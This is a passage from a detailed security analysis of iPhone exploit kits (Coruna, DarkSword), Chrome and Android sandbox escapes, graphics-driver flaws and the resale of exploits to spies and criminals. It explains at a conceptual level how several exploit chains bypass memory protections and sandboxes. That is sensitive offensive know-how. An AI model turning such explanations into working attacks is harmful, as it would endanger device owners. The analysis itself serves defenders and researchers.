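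The attackers got around PPL with a feature of the chip. They wrote to certain hardware registers, the small storage locations through which software controls a component, and this made the chip put data straight into protected memory. Larin searched Apple's firmware, kernel and published source code and found nothing that used these registers, but experiments linked them to the graphics processor. Hector Martin, a well-known hardware hacker, later recognised that a checksum the attackers had to supply was an error-correcting code. This suggests the feature gave direct access to the chip's cache, its fast internal memory, for debugging. Apple then blocked access to the registers.

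How the attackers learned of the feature is still unknown. Larin and colleagues thought they could have discovered it by experiment, but with difficulty, because they would have had to work out that the feature existed, where its registers were and in what order to use them. Somebody may instead have revealed the information by mistake, in which case the attackers' advantage was knowledge rather than skill at finding bugs. Even a very thorough search of the iPhone's software would have turned up no code that used the feature.

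With full control of the phone, the attackers erased the traces of the exploit and opened an invisible Safari window. It loaded a page that checked who the victim was and then attacked the phone again, using a browser flaw (the fourth zero-day) and a second kernel exploit. This exploit used the same kernel and hardware flaws as the first but shared little code with it. The attackers may already have had a browser chain and put the iMessage stage in front of it.

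### The exploits by iOS version

Coruna attacks iPhones through web pages. A script on the page checks that the phone is real, identifies its model and iOS version, and loads the matching browser exploit and then a PAC bypass. The later stages download after that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) draws on a few hundred samples of the kit, including a debug version that one group had put online. That version still contained the developers' internal names, among them the name Coruna and a code name for each exploit.

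These are the five browser exploits.

| Browser exploit | iOS versions covered | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 |
| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 16.7.5 and 17.3 |

Each exploit works from the iOS version in which Apple fixed the flaw used by the previous exploit. Someone who installed iOS 15.2 was safe from buffout but could be attacked with jacurutu, and the same happened at the next three fixes. Together, the exploits in the table cover every version from iOS 13, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

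The other 18 exploits cover the later stages.

| Stage | Exploits and the iOS versions they cover |
|---|---|
| PAC bypass | breezy, 13 to 14.x; breezy15, 15 to 16.2; seedbell, 16.3 to 16.5.1, with variants for 16.6 to 16.7.12 and 17 to 17.2.1 |
| Sandbox escape | IronLoader, 16.0 to 16.4.0; NeuronLoader, 16.4.0 to 16.6.1 |
| Kernel | Neutron and Dynamo, 13.x; Pendulum, 14 to 14.4.x; Photon, 14.5 to 15.7.6; Gruber, 15.2 to 17.2.1; Parallax, 16.4 to 16.7 |
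| PPL bypass | Quark, 13.x; Gallium, 14.x; Carbone, 15.0 to 16.7.6; Sparrow, 17.0 to 17.3; Rocket, 17.1 to 17.4 |

The PAC bypasses also cover successive iOS versions without a gap. Their names suggest that the developers adapted two techniques as iOS changed, so there may have been fewer separate discoveries than bypasses. The kernel exploits overlap, so the kit has two for iOS 15.2 to 15.7.6 and two for 16.4 to 16.7. Neutron and Dynamo count as one kernel exploit in practice, since Dynamo only leaks information about memory.

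The exception is sandbox escapes, which the kit has only for part of iOS 16. On other versions, the kernel exploit could presumably run from inside the browser's sandbox without a separate escape. Kaspersky's *Coruna*, a later analysis of the kit's code, is consistent with this. It reports that the kit chooses its loader based on the iOS version, the chip and whether the compromised process has a particular permission. Kaspersky also found that the newest kernel exploit only supports versions before iOS 17.2, while Google's table goes up to 17.2.1, so coverage of the last versions is less certain than the rest.

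Apple keeps updating older series of iOS for people who have not moved to the next one, so a lower version number does not always mean an older release. Google documented an infection of an iPhone XR running iOS 15.8.5, which is in bluebird's range. Google lists a fix for bluebird only in iOS 16.2, so a person could apparently have kept installing iOS 15 updates and remained exposed.

### What fixing one flaw achieved

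The kit had only one browser exploit for any given iOS version, so each browser fix would have broken the whole chain on updated phones unless the developers had a replacement. But they could keep the later stages. Two of these, Gruber and Carbone, could run after four and all five of the browser exploits respectively, so most of the work behind a chain remained usable each time Apple fixed a browser flaw.

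Losing a later stage might have hurt the developers more. The kit needed a PPL bypass for full control, and from iOS 15.0 until 17.0 it used only one, Carbone. But the developers had a spare in Gallium, their bypass for iOS 14, which they had replaced with Carbone well before they had to. Apple did not fix the flaw Gallium exploited until iOS 15.7.8 and 16.6, and the Triangulation attackers used it on versions up to 16.2.

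The reason for the early switch isn't known. Carbone may have been more reliable, or the developers may have wanted to expose Gallium less often. Either way, the version ranges understate how many options the developers had. A defender who fixed one flaw could not know whether the attackers had a second exploit for that stage.

### Which flaws were zero-days

In every attack Google saw, the exploits were n-days. Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, more than a year after Apple had fixed cassowary, the newest browser flaw. Its observations therefore do not prove that the developers always had a new zero-day ready when Apple fixed the old one, though the table could easily be read that way.

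A developer could also have built the kit by studying Apple's fixes and writing one exploit for each range of versions. The result would have been equally tidy, since each range needs only one exploit. Google's table alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right for buffout, jacurutu and terrorbird.

At least three of the flaws were zero-days at some point:

- **Cassowary**, in the browser. Apple fixed it on 22 January 2024 without crediting an outside researcher, and Google describes it as a known zero-day. Who used it first is not public.
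- **Photon**, in the kernel, which Kaspersky caught in Operation Triangulation.
- **Gallium**, the hardware flaw from the same operation.

The true number is probably higher. Kaspersky's analysts learned of Photon and Gallium only because somebody attacked the company on a network it was monitoring. Google found no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for 11 of the 23 exploits, including all five PAC bypasses, although it warned that its matching might change. Someone building exploits from published fixes would have had less to start from for those 11, though comparing two versions of iOS can reveal an unannounced fix.

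The code also gives some evidence of when the newest chain was written. Kaspersky found checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple processors released in autumn 2023, and assumed that 17.2 was the latest version when the developers wrote those checks. Apple fixed cassowary and Gruber in 17.3, Sparrow in 17.4 and Rocket in 17.5. If the developers had finished this chain by the end of 2023, they could have used it to break into a fully updated iPhone. But Google lists Rocket as working up to 17.4, so they may still have been adding to the kit in 2024.

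If so, Coruna is good evidence that one team could attack current iPhones in late 2023, and Triangulation is direct evidence that attackers using an earlier version of Coruna's code could do so before then. Neither proves that the team had an unbroken supply of zero-days from 2019 on.

### From targeted spying to mass theft

In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company that Google has not named was using the kit. By that summer the same code and exploits were on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and sellers of industrial equipment. The attackers delivered the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google suspects a Russian espionage group it tracks as UNC6353, which also used the later kit DarkSword. Google recovered three of the browser exploits before the attackers' server went offline, and helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean up the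 sites.

At the end of 2025 the kit appeared on a very large set of fake Chinese finance and cryptocurrency websites, run for profit by a group operating from China. The group attacked visitors wherever they were, and its software searched their notes and pictures for the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets. Some comments in that software looked as though a language model had written them. The exploits came from very different developers, who documented them extensively in native English.

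Coruna has gained users since Google's disclosure. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traces more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that sent iPhone owners in over 47 countries to Coruna and newer kits between May and November 2026. The operators choose a kit based on the phone's iOS version, much as Coruna chooses an exploit. According to a comment in their leaked code, one newer kit "fills post-Coruna gap", but the leak did not include that kit.

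Another group bought web traffic from DeadTag, a business that re-registers expired domains that old websites still load code from. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the affected websites received an estimated 135 million visits a month. Nobody has reported how many phones the attackers infected, but the total must be far smaller, because Coruna only works on iPhones running iOS 17.2.1 or earlier. According to *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026), Coruna and DarkSword are also the likely cause of the latest warnings to iPhone owners, but WhatsApp and Telegram have not named the kits involved.

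Coruna stops if it finds that a phone is in Lockdown Mode or that the victim is browsing privately. Google recommends Lockdown Mode to anyone who cannot update, and it evidently worked against this kit. Lockdown Mode may disable something the exploits need, or the developers may have wanted to avoid cautious people, who were more likely to notice an attack and report it. Private browsing is not designed to block exploits, so the fact that Coruna also stops for it fits the second explanation better. If that was the reason, the developers could later remove the check for Lockdown Mode, and the exploits might then work against phones that use it.

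### Where the kit came from

Coruna and Triangulation exploit two of the same flaws, but that doesn't show that the same people wrote them. By 2026 the details of both flaws had been public for years, and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the originals. Kaspersky therefore collected the Coruna kit from links that were still active and compared its code with Triangulation's.

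One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four use the same framework, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed the Triangulation operation. The updated exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and the newest processors, even though Apple had fixed the flaws it uses long before either existed. These checks make sense if all five exploits come from one body of source code, which the developers extended for the newer exploits and then used to rebuild the old one.

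Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author created the kernel exploits in both, and describes Coruna as a continuously maintained successor. The evidence for shared authorship is strong for the kernel exploits but weaker for the browser exploits, which the developers could have bought elsewhere, although Kaspersky also found similar code in other parts of the kit. If Kaspersky is right, the developers lost four zero-days when they were exposed in 2023 but continued their work.

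Kaspersky's comparison does not identify the author. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* recounts an interview in which Larin said his team could not tie Triangulation to any known group. Russian officials blamed the US National Security Agency and offered no evidence.

The evidence that Coruna is American consists of reports and expert opinion. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) attributes the kit to the United States and says that it later leaked or was stolen and resold. iVerify had tracked Coruna independently for several weeks before Google's disclosure, and its co-founder Rocky Cole said that the code resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. TechCrunch reported that two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier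 on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes both accounts. The former employees knew the company's iPhone tools but spoke anonymously, and no public document confirms what they said.

### The Trenchant case and the second-hand trade

Peter Williams, an Australian and former general manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. He admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors did not name his employer, but CyberScoop identified it as Trenchant.

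Williams began in April 2022 and continued until August 2025, even after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said in its release on the sentence that his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he received $1.3 million. The contracts also promised him regular payments for follow-on support, presumably because exploits need adjusting as phones and software change. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

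The broker was Operation Zero, which advertises exploits to customers including the Russian government. The United States sanctioned it in February 2026. US officials say it has sold exploits to customers in non-NATO countries and that these exploits have been used in ransomware attacks, among other things, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The Treasury also said the broker sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

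It is a plausible guess that Williams sold Coruna to Operation Zero and that the broker passed it to Russian spies. The dates fit, since he was stealing exploits both before and after the newest dated parts of the kit appeared. But prosecutors do not mention Coruna in their statements, and the eight components in his case are far fewer than the kit's 23 exploits. The first user Google saw was also a surveillance vendor's customer, who would have had to get the kit through another sale or a different route altogether.

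Google says it does not know how the kit changed hands, but infers "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". Such a market makes economic sense, because an exploit can keep its value for a second or third buyer after the first has stopped relying on it. A spy agency that wants one particular person's phone loses access when that person installs an update, but a thief who attacks everyone who visits a website can still profit if a small share of them have old software.

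Coruna's most advanced parts bypass mitigations with methods that were not public, and Google warns that several groups can now combine these methods with newly discovered flaws. A group that could never have built the kit could use it as a base, but to attack a current iPhone it would still need a new browser flaw and replacements for any later stages that Apple has blocked. A developer's lead can thus shrink suddenly when somebody sells or steals its work, even if its rivals have become no better at finding vulnerabilities.

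## DarkSword, one iPhone chain used by several buyers

Google disclosed DarkSword, a single exploit chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, on 18 March 2026, two weeks after Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes attacks in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine from November 2025 on. DarkSword covers far fewer iOS versions than Coruna, but several unrelated groups were using it at about the same time, and Google could compare their copies. The comparison gives some idea of how much skill a group needs to use a chain that somebody else built.

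### From a web page to the kernel

The attack begins when someone opens a malicious page in Safari, Apple's browser. The chain exploits six vulnerabilities, but only five on any one phone, because two of them are browser flaws for different versions of iOS. The table lists the flaws in the order the attack uses them, with their numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Apple went straight from iOS 18 to iOS 26 when it began numbering versions by year, and it kept issuing fixes for both.

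| Vulnerability | What the attacker gained | Zero-day, according to Google | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31277, in the browser | Control of the web-page process's memory, on iOS before 18.6 | No | 18.6 |
| CVE-2025-43529, in the browser | The same, on iOS 18.6 to 18.7 | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| CVE-2026-20700, in the program loader | A PAC bypass, and so the ability to run code in that process | Yes | 26.3 |
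| CVE-2025-14174, in a graphics library | Entry to Safari's graphics process | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| CVE-2025-43510, in the kernel | Entry to a system service with wider permissions | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |
| CVE-2025-43520, in the kernel | Reading and writing the kernel's memory | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |

Both browser flaws were in JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs scripts on web pages. The engine speeds up scripts that run often by assuming what kind of data they will handle. With the older flaw, a wrong assumption made it treat one kind of object as another. The newer flaw was in the code that determines which objects a script is no longer using. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.2 and iPadOS 26.2* (2025) classifies it as a use-after-free.

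The attackers could now change memory in the process that displays web pages, but PAC still stopped them from running their own instructions. They got past it with a flaw in dyld, the part of iOS that loads programs and the libraries they need. Both browser exploits used this bypass and the same later stages, so the developers could keep most of the chain after a browser fix, as Coruna's developers had.

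Safari passes drawing work to a separate graphics process, which has more rights than the web-page process but still can't reach most of the phone. The attackers entered the graphics process through ANGLE, a graphics library that Google develops and Safari uses. ANGLE didn't properly check the parameters of one drawing operation, so a web page could make it access memory outside the intended area.

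The attackers needed a second sandbox escape to leave the graphics process. The kernel lets two processes share one copy of some data until one of them changes it, and should then give that process a private copy. A flaw in this mechanism let the attackers take control of a service that plays media. From there they exploited a race condition in the kernel's file handling, an error that occurs only when two operations happen in a particular order.

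Google doesn't explain why years of testing missed these flaws. Timing is a plausible reason for three of them. The race condition depends on timing by definition, and the newer browser flaw depends on when the engine releases memory. Apple fixed the memory-sharing flaw with better checks on locks, which control the order in which operations happen. A fuzzer could try the right input many times without hitting the right moment. Timing doesn't explain how the missing check in ANGLE, a more ordinary mistake, survived.

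### Staying in JavaScript

Most earlier iPhone chains ended by installing spyware as native code, instructions the processor executes directly. iOS only runs native code that carries an approved signature. On recent phones, PPL or its successor on newer chips, the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM), enforces this rule even when an attacker can write to the kernel's memory. Coruna included five PPL bypasses for this reason.

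DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, including the final spyware, so the attackers never had to make the phone accept a new binary program. A script doesn't need a signature because the phone treats it as data for JavaScriptCore, Apple's own signed software. After taking over the media service, the attackers loaded a copy of JavaScriptCore into it and ran the kernel exploit there as another script.

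Scripts can't normally call the internal functions of iOS, so the developers built a library that let them do so, an approach Google Threat Intelligence Group considers harder than writing native code. But the library will probably stay useful longer than a PPL bypass, which stops working once Apple fixes the flaw behind it. Much of the library could be reused with the next set of vulnerabilities.

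At least one DarkSword user may have needed more than JavaScript. The spyware program GHOSTSABER accepts commands to record sound and send the phone's location, but the samples contain no code to carry them out. Google suspects that a native module delivered later does this. If so, the module's author needed a way past the protection after all. Another program, GHOSTKNIFE, was written in JavaScript and could record sound, so the code missing from GHOSTSABER doesn't show a limit of JavaScript spyware in general.

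DarkSword's developers did not break PPL or SPTM, which both worked as Apple had designed them. The developers had noticed that spyware doesn't have to be native code. That is an observation about the whole system, not a bug, so a team could have spent years attacking these protections, found nothing wrong, and still not have anticipated DarkSword. This limits what broad defensive scanning can achieve against such attackers. But they still needed five real flaws to reach the kernel, and a scan could have found any of those.

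### The buyers and their mistakes

In early November 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6748 was attacking people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat. At first the group had only an exploit for iOS versions before 18.6. Several days later it added one for 18.6, but the loader, the script that chooses the exploit, then sent the new exploit to every phone, including those that needed the old one. Later that month the group added an exploit for iOS 18.7 and made the same mistake, sending it to every phone.

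PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial surveillance vendor, was more careful. Its loader picked the right exploit, and PARS encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone, which makes them harder for researchers to capture. Google saw this version in Turkey in late November and another PARS customer using DarkSword in Malaysia in January 2026.

The third user was UNC6353, the suspected Russian espionage group that had earlier used Coruna against Ukrainians. From at least December 2025 until March 2026, it attacked visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. Its copy of DarkSword didn't support iOS 18.7, although the other two groups were already attacking that version before the Ukrainian campaign began.

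The Russian group, UNC6353, also seems not to have understood all of its code. DarkSword's landing pages can leave a marker in the visitor's browser, which the other groups using DarkSword checked to avoid attacking the same visitor twice. UNC6353 set the marker but never checked it. Its code includes a comment in Russian about setting the marker in case it is still needed, and Google concludes that the group didn't know whether the later stages relied on it.

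The faulty loaders are weaker evidence of the same thing. Google suggests that PARS Defense and UNC6353 may have corrected the errors themselves, or that UNC6748 may have received an early version, which the developers fixed before supplying the others. In the second case, the developers made the errors. Even so, UNC6748 used the loader without noticing, or without minding, that it sent many phones an exploit written for a different version.

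The users had programmers competent enough to add features such as encryption and extra checks on visitors, but Google's account gives no evidence that any of them could have found the six flaws or built the chain. One developer's skill was enough for attacks in four countries, and each user needed only a way to bring victims to a web page. It isn't known how the users obtained DarkSword, but it may have been through the same second-hand trade that spread Coruna.

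The developers are also unknown. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) calls DarkSword "probably government designed". The developers probably had more than these groups received. Google thinks they also wrote GHOSTBLADE, the spyware UNC6353 used. GHOSTBLADE supports iOS versions older than 18.4 and refers to a missing function whose name may be the code name of another exploit.

### Which attacks used zero-days

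Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025) dates the fixes for both kernel flaws to 3 November 2025, about when Google first saw the chain in use. Phones with that update no longer had two of the five flaws the chain needed. Apple credits itself with finding both, but didn't add them to the public list until 12 December. It hasn't said publicly whether its engineers found them by searching the code or by examining an attack.

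The other three were still zero-days. Apple fixed the newer browser flaw and the ANGLE flaw on 12 December, about five weeks after Google first saw the chain, and released iOS 18.7.3 for older phones the same day. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Apple security advisory (AV25-837)* (2025) warned that attackers were exploiting both flaws. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* (2026) lists the last fix, for the PAC bypass, on 11 February 2026, a little over three months after the chain's discovery.

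The PAC bypass is useful only to someone who can already write to a program's memory, which may be why fixing it could wait. But during the two months between the last two rounds of fixes, an attacker with a new browser flaw could have reused it.

These dates help explain how Google can count three zero-days while Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* says that phones with updated software were not at risk from the reported attacks. Both can be right, because an attack that uses zero-days in its early stages may still need an n-day to finish. Such an attack gets full control only of phones without the latest update. From early November, DarkSword worked this way. Updated phones may still have been open to the first stages, but Google reports no attack that stopped there.

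DarkSword may have been more dangerous before anyone discovered it. The first loader with an exploit for iOS 18.6 did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released in September, so Google thinks the code may be months older than the attacks. If the developers already had the two kernel exploits when they wrote it, they could have broken into a fully updated iPhone. Nobody has published such a case, but Apple wrote that someone may have used the three zero-days against specific individuals on versions before iOS 26. Apple did not say when this might have happened or whether those phones were up to date.

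By contrast, the Ukrainian campaign's exploits worked from the start only on phones that hadn't been updated to iOS 18.7, which had been available for about three months when Google's evidence of the campaign begins. After 11 February, every flaw the campaign used was an n-day.

### The leak and the thefts that followed

Jungco (2026), in *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*, reported that a newer version of DarkSword was on the public web by 24 March, less than a week after Google's disclosure. Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk* cites an iVerify estimate that about 270 million devices were vulnerable. The leak included the full source code, so anyone could now copy an attack that had probably taken its developers a great deal of work. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, note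 that such code is almost never available outside governments and spyware vendors.

Apple had already issued the fixes, but many people had not installed them. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026), the company released iOS 18.7.7 on 24 March and offered it to more phones on 1 April so that owners with automatic updates would receive protection from DarkSword. The wider release suggests that some owners previously had to move to iOS 26 to get the fixes. In the same notice, Apple dates the DarkSword fixes to 2025, but only five of the six were released that year. Apple sent an extra alert to phones on older versions of iOS 18.

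Criminals had little to add to the spyware, because GHOSTBLADE already copied messages, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data when the suspected Russian spies used it. *Gefahr für iPhones* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reported in October that iVerify had examined a bank employee's infected iPhone in August 2026 and found P7, a DarkSword variant with much improved spyware but no new vulnerabilities. P7 steals passwords and wallet data and accepts remote commands, according to *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026).

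The attackers mainly improved how they reached victims. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes two groups that used two variants of DarkSword to attack the same person, who showed no sign of being an important target. The first attack came through an ad that loaded while the person was scrolling through Instagram, and the second came after the person clicked a link. iVerify thinks both groups were after cryptocurrency. Advertising platforms let buyers choose an audience by device and software version, so an attacker can pay to reach only the phones on which an old exploit still works.

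Criminals also spread DarkSword through expired domains, as others had spread Coruna. In a case Parker recounts, a new owner took over a domain in September and sold the traffic from online shops that still loaded a script from it. One buyer ran a fake cryptocurrency trading site that used P7 to attack iPhones on iOS 18.4 to 18.7.2. Apple had fixed both kernel flaws in 18.7.2, so iPhones on that version should have been safe. Like the buyers of 2025, these criminals could apparently run the chain without knowing exactly which iOS versions it worked on.

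On 16 November attackers hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations. They stole payment card details from visitors and used Coruna and DarkSword against those with iPhones, Roshan and Stein reported. Later that month Telegram's chief executive warned that people were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale". The Hacker News reported that WhatsApp would extend its demand that people update over the following weeks, even to phones with no sign of an attack.

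The published accounts of these thefts describe only n-day use. A possible exception is GhostWave, one of the newer kits in the advertising operation that Roshan and Stein uncovered. The operators' leaked code sends GhostWave to phones already protected against DarkSword, including fully updated iOS 18 phones. It also names an exploit file for iOS 26.3, which was missing from the leak. The criminals may have had an exploit for newer phones, or they may have left a place in the code for one they hoped to buy.

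## Chains through Chrome and Android drivers

The attackers behind DarkSword escaped Safari's web-page process through its graphics process. Chrome is divided similarly, and in 2025 researchers identified several exploits that escaped from Chrome on Windows and Android. Google writes Chrome and much of Android, but not the graphics drivers on most phones. These cases therefore give some idea of how much of a chain a browser's maker could find by searching its own code.

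### How Chrome contains a web page

Chrome runs web pages in sandboxed processes called renderers. The browser process, which has much broader permissions, handles the windows and menus, supervises the renderers, and answers their requests. A separate GPU process passes drawing commands to the graphics chip.

An attacker who has taken over a renderer can try to trick the browser process, break into the GPU process or attack a part of the operating system that the renderer can still contact. The escapes identified in 2025 included all three approaches.

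### The V8 sandbox and MiraclePtr

Many attacks start in V8, the engine that runs scripts in Chrome. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), written by V8's developers, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer. V8 contained 60% of those flaws.

Most of V8's flaws are subtle logic errors that only later corrupt memory. V8's developers give a simplified example of a function that replaces some of the numbers in a list. It checks that a position in the list exists, converts the item there to a number and then writes a new value. But a script can supply its own code for the conversion, and if that code shrinks the list, the function may write to a position that no longer exists.

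A memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent this error in handwritten code. But V8 also contains compilers, which turn frequently used scripts into fast machine code while the page is open. A bug in a compiler can make it leave out a check that the machine code needs. Writing the compiler in Rust would not prevent this, because Rust protects the compiler's own memory, not the code it produces. About half of the exploited V8 flaws were in its compilers. Google could remove the compilers and rewrite the rest of V8 in a safe language, but demanding scripts would then run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

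V8's developers instead assumed that attackers would keep corrupting the engine's memory, and tried to confine the damage. They reserved one terabyte of address space for the data that scripts use. To refer to an object in this region, V8 now stores the object's distance from the region's start instead of a full address. An attacker can change the distance, but every possible value still refers to somewhere inside the region. For an object outside the region, V8 stores only the number of an entry in a protected table. An attacker with a typical V8 flaw now needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the renderer's memory, and then still has to escape from the renderer.

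The V8 sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. It is also easier to test than V8 itself, because the developers can give a fuzzer full control of the memory inside the sandbox and see whether it ever damages anything outside. Nearly all the holes they had found by April 2024 were simple mistakes that ordinary checks can prevent, such as trusting a count that an attacker could have changed. The developers still considered the sandbox unfinished then, and the slides of a conference talk, *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), left open how hard it would be to break.

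MiraclePtr, Chrome's protection against use-after-free flaws, counts the references to a piece of memory and prevents its reuse while any remain, so an attacker can't fill it with other data. It covers only the references in Chrome that Google's programmers have converted to it. Use-after-free flaws were still one of the main ways into browsers and kernels in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues.

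Google's evidence that its hardening works is mostly indirect. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days across all products in 2025, and less than 10% were in browsers, a historic low. That figure covers every browser and can't show which defence helped, or whether researchers caught fewer attacks.

### A special value in Windows

None of the 2025 sandbox escapes in that review would have worked on every system the browser runs on, but that doesn't always mean the flaw was in code outside the browser.

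In March 2025 Kaspersky detected infections among people at Russian media outlets, universities and government organisations. They had received emailed invitations to a well-known policy forum, and opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect their computers. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traces the sandbox escape to CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in how Chrome's processes share access to Windows resources.

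Windows gives programs handles, which are numbers that stand for resources such as files or threads (sequences of instructions running within a process). A few special handles have no fixed meaning. One of them means "the current thread", so it refers to a different thread when another thread uses it.

Chrome's renderers can pass handles to one another through the browser process. The attackers sent the special value that means "the current thread". Because the browser process was the one reading this value, it converted it into a real handle that gave access to one of its own threads. The attackers received this handle in the renderer and used it to run their code outside the sandbox.

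The flaw was in Chrome's code, though it depended on a quirk of Windows. Chrome's developers had already blocked the special value for the current process, but not the one for the current thread. Someone at Google who knew how Windows treats these values could have found the flaw by reading Chrome's source code. Firefox's developers then found a similar pattern in their browser, so two well-staffed teams had missed this kind of mistake.

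The exploit did nothing obviously forbidden, which puzzled Kaspersky's researchers at first and might well have hidden the flaw from a fuzzer too. The researchers expect similar flaws in other applications and in Windows services. Now that the pattern is known, searching for it systematically would be a good use of broad defensive scanning.

Kaspersky found similar code in the exploit and in Dante, spyware made by the Italian vendor Memento Labs, and concluded that the attackers had used the company's tools. Memento Labs was formerly Hacking Team, which lost more than 400 gigabytes of internal data in a 2015 hack and got a new owner and name in 2019. It kept improving its old spyware until 2022 and then replaced it with Dante. If Kaspersky is right about the exploit, the company recovered from the exposure of most of its work.

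### A notification that reached Android's core services

CVE-2025-48543 was a flaw in the Android Runtime, the part of the system that runs apps. It let attackers go from a Chrome renderer straight to one of the most powerful processes on an Android phone, without taking over the browser process.

Android processes exchange data by packing objects into messages, which the receiver unpacks. The attackers used the compromised renderer to send a message containing what looked like part of a notification. Inside it, they had hidden an object of a type that no program should be able to create. Unpacking this object caused a use-after-free in system_server, a process that manages much of the phone, and let the attackers run code with that process's privileges.

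Google wrote the code that failed, and could have scanned it as thoroughly as it scans Chrome. It also knew that attackers could escape from Chrome by sending system_server badly packed messages, because Charrier and colleagues had previously seen them do so using flaws that already had fixes. The kind of flaw in this code was apparently new to the public.

The renderer's sandbox had left this route open, presumably because web pages have legitimate reasons to communicate with Android. Someone testing Chrome would probably treat system_server as Android's responsibility, and someone testing the Android Runtime might not consider that its input could come from a web page. This is a guess, since nobody has published why Google missed the flaw, but FORCEDENTRY exploited the same kind of gap at Apple.

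### Flaws in graphics drivers

Web pages can draw three-dimensional graphics through a standard called WebGL. Chrome's GPU process receives the commands and passes them to a library from the maker of the graphics chip. The library runs inside that process and uses a driver in the kernel. A web page can therefore supply input to code that Google didn't write.

One chain attacked phones with Qualcomm's Adreno graphics chips. After taking over the renderer, the attackers used WebGL commands to trigger a use-after-free (CVE-2025-27038) in Qualcomm's library, which let them run code in the GPU process. In the final stage, they exploited Qualcomm's kernel driver.

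The other two flaws have catalogue numbers from 2023 and 2024, so the chain worked only on phones with fairly old software, unless the phone's maker had applied fixes out of order. The attackers may have been using it against outdated phones in 2025. They may also have had the Qualcomm library flaw a year or more earlier, while nobody else knew about it.

A second chain attacked phones with Mali graphics processors (GPUs), designed by the British company Arm. It used a renderer flaw, then CVE-2025-6558 to enter the GPU process, and finally a flaw in the Linux kernel's timers. In the second stage, the web page started a drawing operation and, before it finished, issued a command that should not have been allowed at that point. Arm's library then wrote outside the intended memory.

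Arm and Google share responsibility for CVE-2025-6558, because Arm's library could not safely handle the commands and Chrome passed them on without checking their order. Google's threat analysts Clément Lecigne and Vlad Stolyarov reported the flaw on 23 June 2025, and Google fixed it in July (Paganini, 2025, *CVE-2025-6554 marks the fifth actively exploited Chrome Zero-Day patched by Google*). The fix was in ANGLE, the Google graphics library that DarkSword exploited in Safari. ANGLE now rejects the sequence before it reaches Arm's code.

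Google can test the drivers by sending them commands from a web page, but it would need to do this on many different phones. The libraries are also closed source, so outside researchers can't read their code as they can read Chrome's. When Google finds a dangerous sequence of commands, it can often block the sequence in ANGLE, as it did for Mali. This protects Chrome users without waiting for every phone maker to ship a corrected driver.

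So Google could have scanned the faulty code in the Windows and Android Runtime cases, and some of it in the Mali case. Only Qualcomm's flaws were clearly in another company's code. The attackers had moved away from the general part of Chrome's sandbox, but mostly to code that Google could still have scanned.

### Intellexa's fifteen zero-days

Intellexa sells Predator, spyware that has been active since at least 2019. Google links the company to at least 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days its threat analysts have documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. The Hacker News (2025) lists them. The table groups them by the year in their catalogue numbers, which may differ from the year of first use.

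| Year | Chrome | Android and its drivers | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | V8, and three flaws in other components | Kernel | None |
| 2023 | Three flaws in V8, and one in the graphics library Skia | None | Browser, kernel and certificate check |
| 2024 | None | Arm's graphics driver | None |
| 2025 | V8 | Android Runtime | None |

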